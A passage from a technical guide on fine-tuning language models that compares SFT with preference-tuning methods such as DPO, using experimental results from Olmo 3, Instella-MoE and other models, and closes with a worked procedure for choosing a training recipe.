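The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, so this wasn't displacement in the usual sense. But the SFT term protected only the kinds of response in the training data. On the labelling task, the probability of each token in a correct answer fell by more than three quarters on average. A model that has learned to prefer 200-word answers may no longer reply with a bare label, although Yuan didn't test this explanation directly. Yuan also didn't do a run without the SFT term, so we can't tell whether DPO or SFT caused the damage.

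The scoring method can also make a benchmark score drop when the model hasn't become less accurate. Partway through training, the model scored only 61.6% on copying details because it had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, it scored 98.8%.

### Pairs that don't help, and pairs that don't combine

A larger model can be better than a smaller one in ways that don't help the student. ZeroSearch trains models to search by using another language model in place of a search engine. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer search sessions from a 7B ZeroSearch model over those from a 3B one, its score on MuSiQue fell by 1.3 points. They suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had trained on tasks of different difficulty, so the contrast between them no longer reflected search skill alone. They saw a similar failure with SSRL, another method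 that trains models without a real search engine.

A loss of 1.3 points is within the variation between training runs on this test, so the ZeroSearch data may have done no harm. Data from Search-R1, a similar pair of search models trained with a real search engine, raised the same score by 5.8 points, so the ZeroSearch data was clearly less useful.

Two datasets that each raised scores on their own could lower them when used in succession. On mathematics and knowledge tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5 before training. DPO raised this to 77.2 with pairs from DeepSeek-R1 models and to 74.7 with Qwen3 pairs. Training on one dataset and then the other left the average at 71.0, below its starting score. The same happened to Tülu3-8B, and to both models when Sun and colleagues used ORPO on two sets of search data.

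Too much training is unlikely to be the only cause of the lower scores. Qwen3-8B scored 54.1 after four passes over the best search dataset, slightly above the 53.7 it reached with ordinary training. Training on a mix of all the search datasets also raised the score, from 50.7 at the start to 52.8. The order of training therefore seems to matter, perhaps because training on the second dataset undoes what the student learned from the first.

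### A failure in the training system

AMD's Instella-MoE lost benchmark accuracy under DPO, and its preference data had little to do with the loss. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router in each layer sends each token through only 6 of that layer's 64 specialised parts, called experts. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to the model using the preference pairs made for Olmo 3 Think. Its accuracy fell below that of the SFT model it started from, though the same recipe caused no such loss in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

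The cause was load balancing, which adjusts the router so that no expert gets too many tokens. Part of it raises or lowers a number attached to each expert by 0.001 at every step, whatever the learning rate. This change is small during pre-training, but DPO used a learning rate of only $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Over about 440 steps, these numbers could move by as much as 0.44 while the experts hardly changed. Tokens then went to experts that had not learned to handle them.

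With load balancing on, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens compared with the SFT model. When Liu and colleagues switched it off, the figure was 5%, and DPO improved the model's responses without harming its reasoning.

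## Which method should a developer use, and when?

A developer starting from a base model should run SFT first, because preference tuning is poor at teaching a model to do something it rarely does. Once the model can chat, preference tuning is usually the better way to train on responses from other models. The choice also depends on how much data the developer has, whether a program can check the answers, and which skills the model must keep.

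### Behaviour the model rarely shows

When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to a base model, it kept writing past the end of its answers. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) checked whether other preference-tuning methods have the same problem. They trained the Mistral 7B base model on UltraFeedback with four methods, with and without SFT first. Without SFT first, DPO and a variant called IPO scored worse on MT-Bench than SFT alone, while KTO and CPO did about as well as SFT alone.

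The loss functions may explain the difference. CPO's loss includes the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response as well as a preference loss. KTO trains on single responses labeled good or bad, and its loss on a good response falls as that response becomes more likely. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the difference between two responses, so they can be low even when the chosen response is unlikely.

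The ranking was reversed on MMLU. Models that skipped SFT scored 62.3 to 63.1, compared with 60.9 after SFT alone and 59.1 to 59.9 after SFT followed by preference tuning. Answering multiple-choice questions takes little skill at chatting, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would wrongly conclude that a chat model doesn't need SFT.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) saw the same weakness in mathematics. They read 50 answers to GSM8K problems from each of several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt told it to work step by step in a set format. DPO on 10,000 pairs produced some step-by-step working but not the format, and accuracy hardly improved. When a tenth of the examples were used for SFT before DPO, the model followed the format. On tests like GSM8K, this small share of SFT improved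 scores by 15 to 20%. Starting with SFT also helped KTO, so KTO's success on MT-Bench doesn't mean it can always replace SFT.

The researchers who ran the Alpaca experiments described a similar failure in an online discussion of their work. They used DPO to teach a 30B Qwen3 model to talk like a pirate, with pirate-style responses as the chosen ones and normal responses as the rejected ones, all written by Llama 3.1 8B. DPO didn't damage the model as SFT on another model's responses had, but it also didn't teach the model to talk like a pirate. Longer training and a higher learning rate didn't help. Lowering $\beta$ worked best, but the model then talked like a pirate only some of the time and sometimes wrote nothing but repeated punctuation. SFT on pirate-style responses had changed how student models talked with little harm.

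Another participant reproduced the failure, then added to every prompt a request to play a fictional character. A 235B Qwen3 model given that request answered like a pirate about 60% of the time. All of this evidence is informal and comes from a handful of runs, and the last result involved changing both the prompt and the model size.

The DPO loss suggests why this happened. Suppose the student finds a 100-token pirate response $e^{100}$ times less likely than the normal one, a factor of about 2.7 per token. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.05 once training has improved the pirate response's odds by a factor of $e^{30}$, after which updates are very small. The normal response is still $e^{70}$ times more likely, so the student keeps talking normally. At $\beta = 0.01$, reaching the same loss takes a factor of $e^{300}$, which is more than enough to make pirate speech likely, but a change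 that large could also break the model. In the bold-headings experiment, by contrast, the student already wrote about six headings per response, so DPO only had to strengthen an existing habit.

### Dividing a data budget

Raghavendra and colleagues mainly studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and DPO. In more than 1,000 runs, they trained base models on 100 to 20,000 examples of a single task, which was summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following or grade-school mathematics. They used 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0% of the examples for SFT and the rest for DPO.

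SFT alone was best with fewer than 1,000 examples. Above that, the best results came from giving preference tuning a larger share of the data as the dataset grew, but never all of it. How the examples were divided could matter more than how many there were. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, even the best division was only modestly better than SFT alone.

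These results come from base models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, trained with LoRA adapters. A base model's first few hundred examples teach it how to answer at all, which a tuned chat model can already do. The 1,000-example threshold therefore doesn't justify fine-tuning a chat model on 1,000 responses from a weaker model. In these results, preference tuning needed only a little SFT first, and a tuned chat model has already had far more than that.

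When a model generates the data, cost rarely decides between SFT and preference tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each SFT response from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference judgement, so 10,000 of either cost less than $25. The same number of human examples would cost thousands of dollars, based on the estimates they cite of $0.50 to $1 for a written response and $0.67 for a comparison.

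Judging a large dataset can still be expensive. The GPT-4o labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, or nearly 4 cents for each of its 271,000 prompts. That is over 30 times the price per judgement in the budget study, presumably in part because GPT-4o rated several responses per prompt. The size rule has no labelling cost, and Geng and colleagues generated their responses with only about 6% of the original computation.

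That saving is worthwhile only if the pairs improve the model. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, OLMo2-1B-SFT clearly gained from judged data but not from data labelled by the size rule. At the two prices above, judging 10,000 pairs would cost between $11 and about $370, so most teams can afford to try both kinds of data before generating a full dataset.

### What recent open models do

Leading companies publish little about how they train their models, so the best evidence of current practice comes from fully open models. Olmo 3's developers tested which training stages their 7B Think model needed. The table shows the model's average score on ten benchmarks and four of the individual scores.

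| Training | Average | IFEval | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 57.6 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 62.7 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 82.8 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 82.3 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 |

Using all three stages gave the best average score, and leaving out DPO lowered it by 2.2 points. DPO lowered the IFEval score, but RLVR raised it by more. These scores come from single runs, so the order of the two middle rows could easily change if the developers repeated the experiment.

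DPO's advantage depended on what RLVR could improve by itself. On a mathematics test that RLVR targeted directly, models with and without DPO finished with about the same score. On AlpacaEval, which RLVR didn't improve, the DPO model still scored higher. A developer with good automatic checks for every important skill may therefore get less from DPO than one who also cares about open-ended answers.

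AMD trained Instella-MoE in the same order, and its 2026 report describes every stage. Liu and colleagues ran SFT on about 2.9 million examples, then DPO on 150,000 of the pairs made for Olmo 3. The average over twelve benchmarks was 71.6 after SFT, 72.7 after DPO and 73.2 at the end of training. Almost half of DPO's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, while the IFEval score fell by 4.4 points, more than it did for Olmo 3 on the same kind of data.

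Reinforcement learning on instruction following raised IFEval from 77.1 to 84.1 but cut AIME 2025 from 73.2 to 65.2. Liu and colleagues therefore used the resulting model only as a teacher. They went back to the DPO model and trained it, as the student, on new responses that it generated. The instruction-following model scored every token of the student's responses to instruction-following prompts, and a frozen copy of the DPO model scored the rest. Training rewarded tokens to which the relevant teacher assigned a higher probability than the student did. The final model kept nearly all of the IFEval gain, scoring 83.7, and did not lose accuracy on AIME 2025, where it scored 73.4.

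Neither developer went back to SFT after DPO. Their choices aren't independent evidence for the recipe, because Instella-MoE reuses much of Olmo 3's SFT data as well as its preference pairs.

### Options between the two methods

A developer can add an SFT term to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ on the SFT term sets how strongly training keeps the chosen response likely. This guards against likelihood displacement, and a similar term in ORPO preserved the format of Sun and colleagues' search sessions. But it also trains the student to imitate the chosen response, so if a weaker model wrote that response, a large $\gamma$ brings back the problem that preference tuning was supposed to avoid. Applying the SFT term instead to the student's own good responses, or to correct examples of a format the student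 must keep, should carry less risk, though none of these experiments compared the two choices directly.

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared running supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning in sequence with three ways of combining their losses. The first used a weighted sum of the two losses at every step. The second, ALRIGHT, trained on one loss at each step, picked at random with a fixed probability. The third, MAXRIGHT, trained on whichever loss had the larger weighted gap from the best value that training on it alone could reach.

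In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained with SFT on GPT-4's responses and with DPO on human preferences. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with responses from the preference dataset. Models trained on the two losses in sequence won 57 to 66% of comparisons, and models trained on both together won 82 to 88%. Training on the sum of the two losses at every step took up to 58% more time than training in sequence, while alternating between them added very little.

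The MMLU scores are less convincing. Sequential training scored 72.7 to 73.2 and the combined methods scored 72.3 to 75.5, with no steady pattern as the balance between the losses changed. Differences between training runs could explain much of that spread.

Fernando and colleagues mainly studied DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. They proved that, for some datasets, this sequence never reaches the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts, while randomly alternating between DPO and SFT gets as close as desired. The proof uses a simplified model and doesn't show how common such datasets are. The result is most relevant to teams that want to add new SFT data to a preference-tuned model. They should mix preference pairs into the new training instead of running SFT alone at the end.

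A developer can also train the student on its own outputs. The student can write the chosen responses while a weaker model writes the rejected ones, as in one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, or a teacher can score the student's responses token by token, as for Instella-MoE. The second method needs a teacher model available during training, so a file of saved responses isn't enough. The teacher must also be good enough to learn from, although an earlier version of the student can serve as the teacher when the aim is to restore lost skills.

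### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest the following order of decisions:

1. If the model is a base model, or almost never shows the desired behaviour, start with SFT on the best responses available. With fewer than 1,000 examples for a base model, stop there.
2. If the model is already tuned and the responses come from another model, test preference tuning before any more SFT. A generator's higher benchmark average isn't enough reason to skip this test, as the Olmo 3 student showed.
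3. Use more SFT on a tuned model mainly to teach a new subject or format. Keep only correct responses, try low learning rates, and mix in the student's own responses to general prompts.
4. If a program can check the answers, plan to run RLVR after preference tuning, and test whether it restores any skill that preference tuning weakened.

The second step is the least certain, because the benefit of preference tuning has varied so much between student models and datasets. A team should run small trials before committing to a full dataset.

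### A worked case: an 8B model and responses from a 3B model

Suppose a team has a tuned 8B chat model and a large file of responses from a 3B model. The team wants a better general assistant but doesn't know whether the file would help.

The team should first find out whether the 8B model has already had preference tuning. Preference tuning on weak responses helped Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had no earlier preference tuning, much more than it helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been preference-tuned. The datasets were different, but a team whose model has already had preference tuning should expect a smaller gain.

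Next, the developer should run the student and the model that wrote the responses on the same benchmarks and compare them skill by skill, because similar averages can hide large differences. Qwen 3B and Tülu-3-8B-SFT had similar averages, but Qwen 3B was much better at mathematics and much worse at reading. Its responses could teach the student some mathematics, but imitating them on reading questions would probably do harm.

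DPO also needs rejected responses, which the team can generate with a smaller model from the same family as the 3B model. Before generating many, it should have a judge score responses from the smaller model, the 3B model and the 8B model on about 500 prompts. If the per-prompt difference between the 3B and smaller models' scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 on a five-point scale, the average difference will have a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to tell whether the average is near 0.55, where Geng and colleagues' results levelled off, as long as the judge and its instructions are similar to theirs. The team can also use this sample to check whether length or formatting reveals which model wrote a response, and whether the smaller model often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit.

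The team can then make four trial runs on the same 10,000 prompts. That should be enough for a first look, since Saeidi and colleagues got their best MT-Bench scores when they used 1,000 to 10,000 of about 63,000 pairs.

| Trial | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| DPO, 3B responses over the smaller model's | Does the size rule work for this student? |
| DPO, the same pairs with random labels | Does any gain depend on which response is preferred? |
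| DPO, the 8B model's own responses over the 3B model's | Are the 3B responses more useful as rejected ones? |
| SFT on the 3B responses, at DPO's learning rate and at a higher one | Does imitation help, and is any harm due to larger steps? |

All four should use the same batch size, and each DPO trial should try the same two or three learning rates. The team should repeat the best run of each kind with another random seed and compare models question by question, because otherwise differences of less than a point or two will mean little. It should also track the probability of the chosen responses during DPO, and test refusals, jailbreaks and any output format its product needs.

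Several results should change the plan:

- **The size rule helps and random labels don't.** The team can scale up in stages, testing as it goes, because some skills peak before others.
- **Random labels help just as much.** The student isn't learning from the quality gap. Before scaling up, the team should look for a general effect of training on these prompts, such as a change in answer length.
- **Neither helps.** The next trial should use judged responses from several generators, including a weak one. If the first run did no harm but barely changed the model, a longer run is worth trying too.
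- **The 8B model's own responses work better as the chosen ones.** The 3B responses then belong on the rejected side, and the team doesn't need the smaller model.
- **SFT does best.** The 3B model may be stronger in the skills that matter to the team. If the gain holds with a second seed, the team should use SFT for those skills and leave out the prompts on which the 8B model is better.
- **Only AlpacaEval 2 improves.** The student may have learned a style that the judge likes. People should compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
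- **The chosen responses become much less likely and scores fall.** A small SFT term, or pairs whose responses differ more clearly, may help.

Developers should keep testing a model even when its average score is good, because individual scores may still have fallen. In Geng and colleagues' version of this case, the 8B student's average rose, but its score on HumanEval, the original coding test, fell from 86.2 to 84.4. The drop is within the margin of error, although the score also fell with the other three preference datasets they tried. The student also lost much of its resistance to jailbreaks. A team building an internal mathematics tool might accept that loss, but a team running a public chatbot should fix it before release.
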